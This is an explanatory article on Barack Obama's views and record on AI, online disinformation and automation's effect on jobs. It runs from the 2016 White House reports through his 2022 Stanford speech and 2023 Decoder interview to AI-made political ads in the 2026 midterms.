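# Barack Obama on AI, disinformation and the future of work since leaving office

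## What Obama said about AI as president, and the record since

Barack Obama, a Democrat, was president of the United States from January 2009 to January 2017. He has held no public office since, so his statements about artificial intelligence (AI) do not bind companies or regulators. His influence comes through his party. In October 2026, days before the midterm elections, the Associated Press still described him as the Democrats' "best motivator" in a report PBS News published as *Obama, in Midwest, assails 'cruelty' and indecency from Trump and his allies* (2026).

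Сизов (2026), in *Обама закликає демократів мати «чіткий план» захисту штучного інтелекту*, summarized New York Times reporting for Ukrainian readers that Obama had offered to be a sounding board for AI executives and had talked with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Both companies are frontier labs, meaning they build the most capable AI models. When Obama urged Democrats that September to treat AI as a central priority, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, agreed that AI called for decisive action. Sargent (2026) discussed the warning in the New Republic, in *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI*, and complained that most Democrats had roughly the right position on AI but argued for it too narrowly.

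In a written statement that Hindustan Times' *Obama backs AI slowdown as Trump rejects tighter guardrails* (2026) covered on 15 September, Obama said he had followed AI for more than a decade. Documents from his last year in office barely support this claim. His administration set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI in May 2016, ten years and four months before the statement.

### Two White House reports

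That subcommittee wrote the first of two reports on AI, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the White House released on 12 October 2016. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had first consulted the public through five workshops, co-hosted with universities and other associations, and a request for information that drew 161 responses. Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, signed the report, so it is good evidence of his administration's policy but weaker evidence of his own opinions.

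The policy largely encouraged AI. Private companies would drive most of the progress, and the government would pay for the basic research that companies neglect because they cannot capture the returns. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the report recommended spending more. It quoted Jason Furman, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, as saying that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]".

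The report's approach to regulation started from existing rules. Cars and aircraft already have safety regulators, so when a manufacturer adds AI to either, the report said officials should first ask whether current rules deal with the risk, and adapt them if they don't. Officials should count the risks AI removes, such as drunk driving, as well as those it brings. Where a rule threatened to slow a useful product, they should look for a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety. The main worked examples, self-driving cars and drones, were both products with AI built in.

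The report did raise concerns in other areas. It discussed the risk scores that some American judges use in sentencing and bail hearings, citing evidence from the news organization ProPublica that one commercial tool produced racially biased scores. It also relayed a warning from AI experts that the behavior of advanced systems is hard to understand and predict. It recommended that industry keep the government informed about AI progress, including whether any major milestone was likely soon.

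Companies were free to ignore this request. A president can instead direct federal agencies by executive order, a written instruction based on powers the president already has. An order needs no vote in Congress, so it is quick to issue and easy for a successor to undo. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

In their 2016 covering letter, Holdren and Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed human intelligence across the board within 20 years. By December, the wording in the equivalent letter had changed to "unlikely".

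That second letter introduced the report on jobs that the October document had asked for, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). Its best-known figures are researchers' estimates of the share of American jobs under threat over the next decade or two, which ranged from 9 to 47 percent. The estimates varied so widely mostly because the researchers counted different things.

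The high figure comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. They asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace, worked out which features made an occupation replaceable, and then added up the people employed in the occupations at risk. The low figure comes from researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They objected that machines take over tasks, and that an occupation is made up of several tasks. The White House gave the example of a school-bus driver, who also looks after children. If the bus drives itself, somebody still has to look after them. Counted this way, few jobs disappear completely, though a great many change.

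The distinction matters for Obama's later remarks on the subject. Economists now often measure AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. An occupation with high exposure may lose workers, or it may keep them all and get more done. Neither an exposure figure nor the 47 percent figure, which described what technology could feasibly replace, is a forecast of job losses.

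The two studies' estimates of how many jobs were at risk differed fivefold, but both showed greater risk for lower-paid or less-educated workers. The Council of Economic Advisers sorted the Oxford results by pay and found that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of jobs paying between $20 and $40 and 4 percent of those paying more than $40. The OECD study, which sorted workers by education, found that about 44 percent of Americans who had not finished high school held jobs made up of highly automatable tasks, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

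The Council separately estimated that self-driving vehicles would threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million of the jobs held by the 3.7 million people who drove for a living. More than half of the affected jobs were in heavy trucking. The Council based this total on the estimated share of jobs affected in each occupation, such as 80 to 100 percent for heavy-truck drivers and 30 to 40 percent for school-bus drivers. It cautioned that the total left out any new jobs the technology might create and that the change could take years or decades.

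The White House was not very alarmed about the economy as a whole. According to its report, shrinking and closing businesses already destroyed about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, and other businesses normally created slightly more. It was more worried about the people who would lose their jobs. Studies of workers who had lost jobs in earlier upheavals found them earning at least 10 percent less than before, even ten or more years later. The White House therefore recommended better schooling and retraining, stronger unemployment insurance, more bargaining power for workers and changes to the tax system. It also argued for further investment in AI.

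Ten years later, the weakest part of the report is its account of what machines could not do. The report stated that AI "cannot replicate social or general intelligence, creativity, or human judgment", and much of its confidence about well-paid and well-educated workers rested on that claim. Models that write serviceable prose and computer code have since weakened the claim considerably. By 2025 Obama himself was warning about white-collar jobs such as law, accounting and programming, which his White House had considered relatively safe.

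### In his own words, 2016 and 2017

Obama speaks for himself in two records from the same months. The first is a conversation in the magazine WIRED, whose November 2016 issue he guest-edited. According to MIT News, he chose Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him. WIRED's editor in chief, Scott Dadich, moderated the conversation at the White House, and the magazine published it online on 12 October, the day the first report came out. The quotations here come from press reports of the conversation.

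Obama talked mainly about specialized AI, which does one kind of task, rather than general AI, which would do whatever a person can. He thought specialized AI had been "seeping into our lives in all sorts of ways" without people noticing, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence*, and he wanted the public to worry about the values its makers build into it. He thought general AI was worth thinking about because it "stretches our imaginations". His view of AI's economic effects was close to his advisers'. ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* quotes him as saying that AI could bring "enormous prosperity and opportunity", but also, "It could increase inequality. It could suppress wages."

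In conversation, Obama also complained that America's commitment to basic research had weakened. He partly blamed ideology, which he said had worn away people's confidence in acting together. The October report also argued for public research money, but on economic rather than political grounds.

The second record is Obama's *Farewell Address* (2017), which he gave to the country from Chicago on 10 January, ten days before he left office.

 

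Obama delivered that farewell address to a crowd in his home city. In a short passage on technology, he said that "the next wave of economic dislocations won't come from overseas" but from automation, which was eliminating "a lot of good, middle-class jobs". He did not single out AI. He called for a new social compact, with education for every child, stronger unions, an updated safety net and a tax code that kept the winners of the new economy from avoiding their obligations. Most of this matches the December report, then three weeks old. However, the report had described the threat as greater for lower-paid jobs than for middle-class ones, although heavy-truck drivers, who earned an average of $20.43 an hour, could count as either.

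Later in the address, Obama said Americans had retreated into bubbles, "especially our social media feeds", and had begun "accepting only information, whether it's true or not, that fits our opinions". He counted this among the threats to democracy, because people who share no baseline of facts cannot compromise. As he described it in that speech, the fault lay largely with citizens and their habits.

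In later statements, Obama focuses more on the people who spread falsehoods and the companies that carry them. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people. Misinformation is false content that people spread without meaning to deceive, as when someone forwards an invented story they believe. AI has made deepfakes, one form of disinformation, much cheaper to produce. A deepfake is a video, recording or image made with AI that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not.

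### The statements since he left office

The main later statements on AI, disinformation and work are these:

- **April 2022:** a speech at Stanford University on disinformation and online platforms.
- **November 2023:** an interview about AI and regulation on *Decoder*, a podcast from the technology site The Verge.
- **2025:** short social media posts about AI and jobs.
- **3 April 2025:** a conversation with Steven Tepper, the president of Hamilton College, in New York State.
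- **June 2025:** a conversation with the historian Heather Cox Richardson at the Connecticut Forum.
- **16 September 2025:** a talk in Erie, Pennsylvania, for the Jefferson Educational Society.
- **10 September 2026:** remarks on AI to Democratic donors at a private fundraiser with Jeffries.
- **Mid-September 2026:** a written statement in favor of slowing AI development.
- **18 September 2026:** the date set for a conversation at Colgate University, in New York State.

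In October 2026 Obama campaigned in Ohio and Michigan. IBTimes UK's *Obama Blasts Trump Allies Over 'Cruelty' and Rising Costs as Democrats Rally* (2026) summarized his targets there as a Republican advert in Ohio, the cost of living and immigration.

### What each kind of record can show

Some of these statements are better evidence of what Obama thinks than others. A prepared speech, such as the one at Stanford, gives his considered position. He and his staff had time to choose the words and check the facts, so a reader can fairly hold him to both. But there is nobody to interrupt him. A written statement has the same strength and weakness, and is usually shorter.

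Obama's wording is looser in a long interview, but the interviewer can object, and his answer shows whether he has a reply or gives ground. *Decoder* is therefore the better source for how he handles the difficulties of regulating AI. His live remarks and posts mostly show which points he emphasizes when time is short or thinks worth sharing with his followers. They seldom have room for reasons, and hardly ever for sources.

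Transcripts are available for two of Obama's 2025 conversations, in Rev's *Obama Speaks at Hamilton College* and, for the Connecticut Forum, from The Singju Post. WRVO's *Obama tackles 'controversial topics' in visit to Erie* (2025) gives the date of the Erie event, and the student newspaper Allegheny Campus reported that he discussed the future of AI, among other subjects, before more than 8,000 people there. Colgate University announced its event as a conversation about leadership, public service and citizenship, but the announcement is not evidence of what he said.

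Obama spoke to donors at a private fundraiser, and the public knows of his remarks because his office gave the New York Times a partial transcript, according to The News International's *Obama urges democrats to build AI plan before it’s too late* (2026). The date comes from 千龙网's *美国前总统奥巴马：人工智能可能带来“危险* (2026), a Chinese repost of a Reuters report. A transcript is more reliable than a donor's memory, but Obama's office chose the extract, so it is better evidence of what he wanted the public to hear than of what else he told the donors.

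The extract also has the usual limits of live remarks. Obama wanted Democrats to think concretely about job displacement. In a passage quoted by the Associated Press in Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), he asked, "Where is that going to hit? How are we going to respond?" His White House had answered the first question in December 2016 with wage bands and a table of driving jobs.

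## The prepared speech: disinformation and platforms, Stanford 2022

Obama gave his fullest account of online disinformation in a speech of about an hour at Stanford University on 21 April 2022. The university's Cyber Policy Center and his foundation hosted the event. Stanford News' *‘Regulation has to be part of the answer’ to combating online disinformation* reported an audience of more than 600 in the hall and more than 250,000 online. Hendrix (2022), in *Transcript*, published the text on the website Tech Policy Press, corrected to match the speech as delivered.

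### How platforms weaken democracy

Obama named several causes of democratic decline, including globalization, automation and the shrinking of unions and churches. He considered the change in how people get information one of the biggest. But he also credited MySpace, Meetup and Facebook with helping his volunteers get him elected.

He argued that some of the harm comes simply from connecting billions of people. Forty years ago a conservative in rural Texas took no offense at life in San Francisco's Castro District, because he didn't know about it. Most Americans also watched the same three television networks, which often left out women and people of color but gave viewers a shared set of facts. Now people have far more sources and tend to pick those that confirm what they already think.

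He blamed the rest on choices the companies had made. The companies earn money from advertising, so they want users to stay. They therefore use engagement ranking, which orders a feed by predicted clicks, shares and comments. If angry posts attract more comments, the ranking will place them higher even if nobody at the company prefers them, and people who want an audience will learn to write them. In Obama's words, "inflammatory, polarizing content attracts and engages". He added that platforms had taken advertising revenue from newsrooms. In his farewell address five years earlier, he had blamed Americans' retreat into bubbles largely on their own habits.

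Obama supported this with examples rather than studies. He said that about one in five Americans was still refusing a Covid vaccine, that most Republicans thought Biden's election was illegitimate, and that hate speech on Facebook had played a part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Only the last example ties a platform closely to the harm. A sitting president made the claim of a stolen election, and he would have had an audience even without Facebook.

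Obama then argued that people who want to weaken a democracy need only spread enough dirt that "citizens no longer know what to believe", even if nobody believes their lies. He said Vladimir Putin and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, understood this. If he is right, a flood of falsehoods could do damage without persuading anyone of a particular claim, and a survey of who believes which falsehood would not measure that damage.

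Obama said Russian interference in the 2016 election had not surprised his administration, but he regretted not having seen "just how susceptible we had become to lies and conspiracy theories". He didn't blame Putin for that weakness, saying "We did it to ourselves." He had sounded more confident in Estonia in 2014, when he told an audience that lies were "no match for the truth", as the Substack writer jjmilt recalls in *Obama*.

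His defense of his own record is less convincing. He said that before the 2016 election he had directed intelligence officials to expose Russia's efforts, including its use of social media. Officials publicly accused Russia on 7 October 2016, but their statement dealt with stolen emails and did not mention social media. The Washington Post's *Barack Obama’s smart way to change the disinformation debate* (2022), an editorial that welcomed the speech, suggested that he may have done too little against Russia's online campaign as president.

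Obama spent only a few sentences of the speech on AI, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He predicted that with AI "disinformation will grow more sophisticated". He had already watched deepfake demonstrations in which he appeared to say things he had never said. He thought that without standards, the consequences for elections, courts and rules of evidence would be "frightening and profound".

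### Three stipulations and the free-speech objection

Before turning to remedies, Obama made three stipulations to head off familiar arguments:

- Platforms did not create society's divisions. Racism, sexism and religious conflict are all older than the first tweet.
- Nobody can remove all offensive content from the web, and it would be wrong to try. He called himself "pretty close to a First Amendment absolutist", after the part of the US Constitution that protects speech from the government.
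- Any rule about distributing content involves value judgments. People can still tell opinions from facts, and honest mistakes from deliberate deception.

He then said that any proposal should be judged by whether it "strengthens or weakens the prospects for a healthy, inclusive democracy". This test included robust debate, the rule of law, decisions based on the best available information, and people's rights and dignity. It is too broad to settle hard cases. For example, a rule that slows the spread of dubious posts might give people better information but also discourage debate, and Obama did not say which should count for more.

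Critics on the right and the left took the speech as a case for censorship. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2022) called it a campaign for government-controlled speech, and Black Agenda Report, a left-wing site, accused him of spending more than an hour advocating social media censorship. In remarks quoted in The Blaze's *Obama promptly gets called out for demanding govt intervention*, the law professor Jonathan Turley likened Obama to "a vegetarian absolutist while calling for mandatory meat consumption". On this view, someone who supports free speech except for whatever he considers disinformation does not support it where it matters. Turley (2023), in *Absolute Nonsense*, repeated the charge when Obama described himself in similar terms the next year.

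Obama's stipulations answer part of Turley's criticism. In Hendrix's transcript, Obama's list of lies, quackery and racist tracts describes what people find in their feeds, but Turley quoted it as a list of exceptions to free speech. Obama also said he had little confidence that any one person or organization, public or private, should decide who gets to hear what. He pointed out that the First Amendment limits the government, while companies already decide what to allow and promote, as The New York Times does. His main proposal, disclosure, would not require an official to rule on whether a post is true.

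The newspaper comparison also helps his critics. The government can't tell The New York Times what to put on its front page. If ranking a feed is a similar editorial decision, the First Amendment protects it from regulators too. The Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in 2024, in a dispute over Texas and Florida laws, but didn't decide whether it covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Obama also wanted regulation that would slow "the spread of harmful content", and somebody would have to decide what counts as harmful. He said that companies, experts and affected communities should help design the rules, but he didn't say who would make the final decision.

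### Remedies for the supply of disinformation

Obama divided his remedies between the supply of what he called toxic information and the demand for it. On the supply side, he believed platform companies sincerely wanted to limit hate speech and incitement, and he praised designs that slow sharing with small obstacles. But he said that people who spread disinformation had learned to stay just within the published rules, and that the companies had a financial reason to leave such posts alone. He therefore wanted public oversight, citing the safety rules for cars, aircraft and medicines and postwar broadcasting rules such as the Fairness Doctrine. He allowed that industry standards might sometimes replace regulation, but not everywhere.

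The legal debate centered on Section 230, the US law under which platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. Obama doubted that wholesale repeal was the answer. He suggested that Congress consider reforms, including holding platforms to a higher standard of care for the advertising they carry. Advertising is an easier case than ordinary posts because platforms take money for it and can check it before it runs. Section 230 still gives platforms their general protection.

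He was more definite about disclosure. He said "the bigger issue is what content these platforms promote", though people argue mostly about what users post, and that outsiders can't see how the companies decide. He compared the platforms to a meat packer with a secret way of keeping hot dogs fresh, who has to tell the meat inspector about it but not the rest of the world. Platforms could likewise keep their trade secrets from competitors while showing researchers and regulators how their ranking works. The comparison is good up to a point, but nobody has yet agreed on how to measure a harmful feed, whereas meat inspectors have agreed limits for contamination.

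Obama named two models for such disclosure. The first was the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would have made platforms share data with approved researchers. Its sponsors introduced it in December 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress passed neither version. The second was the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks. Negotiators reached a deal on it two days after he spoke, and it has applied in full since February 2024. It requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the law, partly for obstructing researchers.

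### Remedies for the demand, and the Fox News experiment

On the demand side, Obama asked citizens to check sources and think before sharing, and schools to teach children to do the same. He wanted technology companies to help pay for local journalism, because he thought politics had become more ideological as the news became more national. He also wanted new civic groups, online and offline, where young people could practice debating, voting and deciding things together.

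These remedies depend on many schools, donors and local organizations, so no single law or program shows their overall progress. Some platforms have made things harder for journalism. Facebook's ranking changes, for example, reduced the visibility of news, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

To show that people's views can change, Obama cited an experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN. He warned that it was only one study and told his audience to "take it with a grain of salt".

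Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN, and invited them to take paid surveys. According to Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, 763 people took part. Their average age was 54, and they watched about 14 hours of Fox's prime-time programs a week. Ninety-two percent called themselves Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022).

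The researchers picked about 40 percent of these people at random and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN on weeknights from 31 August to 25 September 2020. The others received no money to switch. The paid viewers watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The researchers quizzed them about the programs to check that they were watching, and on average they got 12.4 of 15 questions right.

The researchers surveyed both groups three days after the payments stopped. The paid viewers were 7 points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Biden would end police funding, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. Obama's summary, that some views had moved by "five, eight, ten points", was roughly right, though slightly high compared with those figures. The paid viewers also rated Trump 3 points lower on a scale of how warmly people feel toward someone.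 Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how people voted.

Obama did not mention that the effects faded. Within two months most of the paid viewers had gone back to Fox News and, Lempinen reported, to their old opinions. Kalla called the later data inconclusive, though many of the effects seemed to have gone. Lempinen's article came out thirteen days before the Stanford speech, so this information was already public. The experiment supports Obama's view that opinions aren't fixed, but it also suggests that they revert when people return to their usual news. The Journal of Politics published the study in 2025, according to Poliscidata's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

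### What later experiments found about feeds

The Fox News experiment was about television. The main field experiments on social media feeds came out after Obama's speech. They support his claim that ranking changes what people see, but only partly support his claim that it divides them.

Two of these experiments took place on Meta's platforms during the 2020 election, with the company's cooperation. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which fits Obama's account of why companies rank feeds. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more untrustworthy content on both platforms, so Meta's usual ranking was apparently reducing the amount of untrustworthy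 content people saw. Their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of information bubbles. They found that the median American user got about half of their Facebook feed from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 15 percent from the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from their own side. Political posts made up about 7 percent of what the median user saw.

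The researchers then cut like-minded content by about a third for some of 23,377 volunteers from late September to late December 2020. Those participants saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. None of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably, including belief in false claims and dislike of the other party. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarizes a third experiment from the same project, in which removing reshared posts did not change political attitudes either.

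These results count against the simplest version of Obama's argument, that changing the feed would soon calm people down. They don't rule out effects that had built up over years. An experiment on X suggests how such effects might last. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

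People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to the ranked feed leading people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the ranking stopped. If they are right, an experiment that switches the ranking off, as the Meta experiment did, would not measure the effects the ranking had already had.

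Gauthier and colleagues' findings also support Obama on what ranking promotes. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, and posts from news organizations appeared 58 percent less often. However, neither switch changed people's party loyalty or how they felt about the other party. The shift in opinions appeared among about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, most likely by choice, and who may differ from other users. X's ranking in 2023 favored conservative posts, so the result may not apply to other platforms.

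The best evidence that hostile posts divide people comes from another experiment on X, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). The researchers kept the ranked feed but changed how much hostile political content people saw in it. They used a browser extension and a language model to identify posts in each participant's feed that expressed, for example, partisan hatred or support for undemocratic practices. They moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. The changes lasted a week in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study.

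Participants who saw less of the hostile content felt about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party than a comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more of it felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term trend in American polarization, although they didn't test whether the changes lasted. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which complicates Obama's account. A platform might therefore be able to demote hostile posts without losing much engagement.

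Both teams that studied X worked without the company's help. Gauthier and colleagues say that working independently meant doing without a larger sample and direct data on which feed most participants used. The access Obama proposed could have given researchers both.

### AI-made political content in 2026

Obama's forecast about the amount and quality of what people would make with AI has held up well. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns. For the 2026 midterms, it had found 33 such ads by May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*) and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million behind them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October the count was 220, with more than $137 million behind them, according to Rogelberg's *Political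 campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Republican groups accounted for 81 percent of those ads and 88 percent of the spending. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cited a total of $187 million and reported that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

These totals include ads that use AI only for stock footage, such as a handshake, and leave out AI-made ads that the researchers didn't recognize, so they don't measure disinformation. Some of the ads were deepfakes. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI-made ads mocking Talarico, and PolitiFact described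 the figure in them as lifelike. Obama had talked mostly about foreign governments and online trolls, but these ads came from an American campaign and a domestic political group.

The spending figures don't measure whether the ads changed anyone's mind. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims may influence voters even when they recognize an ad as AI-made. He also worried that voters would decide, "I'm not going to believe anything". That worry is very close to Obama's argument that doubt is enough, but it is an expert's warning, not a measured effect.

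The standards Obama called for now exist in part. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-made media in political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Most of these laws require a label, and some states prohibit certain content. The federal government does not require labels. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the many ads without one. In May, 48 percent of the ads that the Wesleyan researchers had found disclosed their use of AI. By October, with far more ads in circulation, fewer than 30 percent did.

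## The interview and written statements: how AI should be regulated

Obama turned from platforms to AI itself eighteen months after the Stanford speech. On 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Obama published a written statement supporting it. A few hours after the signing, he recorded an interview for *Decoder* with Nilay Patel, editor in chief of The Verge, which published it on 7 November as *Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet*. Patel says in the accompanying notes that he wanted to talk to Obama the constitutional law professor more than Obama the politician. Much of the conversation is therefore about free speech law, where Obama's answers were least settled.

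### What the order required

Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies. Its main requirement for companies was based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president require information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to report it to the government. The number of operations roughly indicates how capable a model will be, and a company can calculate it before the model exists. Reaching the threshold would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Few if any models of 2023 had used that much computation, so the rule mattered mostly for the next generation.

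Companies above the threshold had to say how they protected the model from theft and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Public Radio East (2024) described this second requirement as the part of the order with "some teeth". Nobody needed a license to train or release a model.

Patel told Obama that the order required watermarking, which means marking content to show that AI made it. In fact, the order directed the Commerce Department to develop guidance on labeling, mainly for the government's own material, and did not require private companies to label anything. It also directed agencies to hire AI specialists quickly.

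A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed more than 100 actions on schedule. In his 2023 statement, Obama had asked Congress to look in the order for work to fund. But Congress never wrote the reporting requirement into law, so it ended when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Obama's part in the order

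Press reports that week credited Obama with some of the work on the order. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, attributed their headline claim to aides, but the details they gave describe meetings and advice rather than drafting. An Obama aide told them that Obama had met AI executives and pressed them on bias, discrimination and national security. An official said he had also met congressional leaders, including Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*, which summarizes an NBC News report, cites aides to both men who said Obama held video meetings with White House staff at Biden's request and helped prepare companies to accept testing before release.

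Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told Landers and Barr that Obama's advice "has been critical". Obama told Patel that he had talked with the administration and technology leaders. These accounts show that he advised the White House, but not that any particular provision came from him. The people describing his role all worked for him or for Biden, and had reason to present the policy as a joint success.

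### Social media as the warning

Obama's main argument for acting early was that government had acted too late on social media. In his written statement, reproduced in Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden’s Executive Order*, he said that a small group of people had made most of the decisions "with almost no oversight", and that much of the damage had happened by the time the harm became clear. Biden (2023) had drawn the same lesson that July in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*.

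Patel said that the country had "basically failed to regulate social networks" and still had no comprehensive privacy law, and he asked what Obama would take from that failure. Obama replied that the order was the beginning of a framework. Neither man dwelt on who should have regulated the networks. Facebook grew from about 150 million users to nearly 1.9 billion while Obama was president, but he did not discuss what his own administration might have done.

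In the transcript of The Verge's recording, Obama said that frontier labs should disclose their safety protocols, tell the government which tests they use and accept "some independent verification". He said existing laws might cover some uses of AI, such as in medicine, and his White House had taken that approach in 2016. He thought new rules were more likely to be needed where even the developers were not confident about what their models were doing. Those rules would have to be flexible because the models were changing so quickly.

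Obama remembered 2016 less accurately. He said he had commissioned that year's AI report from John Holdren and John Podesta, but Podesta had left the White House in February 2015, after leading an earlier review of big data.

### Why companies ask for rules

Patel pointed out that AI companies were asking for regulation, which is unusual in Silicon Valley, and asked whether they only wanted to protect their position. Rules that cost a large company little can be ruinous for a small one, or for volunteers who publish open-source models that anyone can use and change.

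Obama accepted that some suspicion was justified, but said his conversations with technology leaders had shown him "for the first time, some genuine humility". One executive he did not name had compared AI to electricity. Obama thought these leaders feared that a race with no rules would end in an accident bad enough to ruin the business for everyone. His explanation is plausible, but it also suited the executives, who were talking to someone the president listened to. A company may sincerely fear an accident and still prefer the rules that hurt its rivals most.

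Patel then raised the view that any constraint on technology is bad. Obama disagreed, saying that shoppers buy food because they trust that it won't poison them, and that good standards can speed up progress. His example was the airbag, which critics had said would kill the automobile until engineers made it safer and cheaper. But carmakers resisted a federal requirement for about two decades before a 1991 law settled the matter, and early airbags killed some children and small adults before regulators changed the standard. The example shows that an industry can survive a safety rule it fought, but it is weaker evidence that rules speed up innovation.

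### Deepfakes, free speech and responsibility

Patel asked how the government could make Adobe label some uses of Photoshop and not others without breaching the First Amendment. Obama did not expect a "blanket rule". He thought the law should treat a satirical deepfake of a former president differently from one used to torment a 13-year-old girl.

Patel then asked whether the rules should apply to the person who makes the fake, to toolmakers such as Adobe and Google, or to networks such as Facebook. Obama said only that "we're gonna have to sort out" who is responsible. Congress later settled part of this question with the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

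Obama again called himself close to a First Amendment absolutist and said that free speech should be the default even on private platforms. But he added that "we've never had completely free speech", citing child pornography and then the limits courts allow on the time, place and manner of speech. These fall under separate doctrines. Child pornography has no constitutional protection because of what it is. Courts uphold limits on time, place and manner, such as a ban on loudspeakers at night, only if they apply regardless of what the speaker is saying. A law against disinformation would depend on what the speaker is saying, so the second doctrine would not support it. The first doctrine covers a short list of exceptions, and the Supreme Court has been reluctant to add lies to it. In 2012, the court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals.

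### Common carriers and the airwaves

The sharpest exchange was about common carriers, businesses such as phone companies that have to serve everyone on the same terms and do not choose among their messages. Obama said platforms were "more than just common carriers" because they moderate content and sell advertising based on their choices. He argued that society can therefore reasonably ask how they make those choices.

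Patel replied that this created a dilemma. If the law treats platforms as common carriers, the government is already regulating them, because it forbids them to choose what they carry. If they exercise editorial judgment, the First Amendment protects that judgment and regulation becomes very difficult. He worried that politicians would get around the problem with disguised speech rules, and said copyright was already the most effective speech regulation on the internet. Obama answered that the country needed a "much more robust public conversation" and some broad principles that favored neither party, which does not resolve the dilemma. His fallback, disclosure, is easier to defend than an order to carry or remove posts, but a company can still object that the government is forcing it to speak.

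Obama then said that the country had written rules for radio and television before and could do so again. One of his examples was the Fairness Doctrine, a policy that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 1949. It required broadcasters to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views a reasonable hearing.

The Supreme Court upheld the policy in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* in 1969. A radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused to give Cook free time to reply. The FCC ordered it to, and the station argued that the order violated its freedom of speech. The Court reasoned that two stations on one frequency in the same area drown each other out, so the government has to license one and turn others away. Because the licensee can broadcast only if others are kept off the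 frequency, the Court held that the government may require it to share its airtime.

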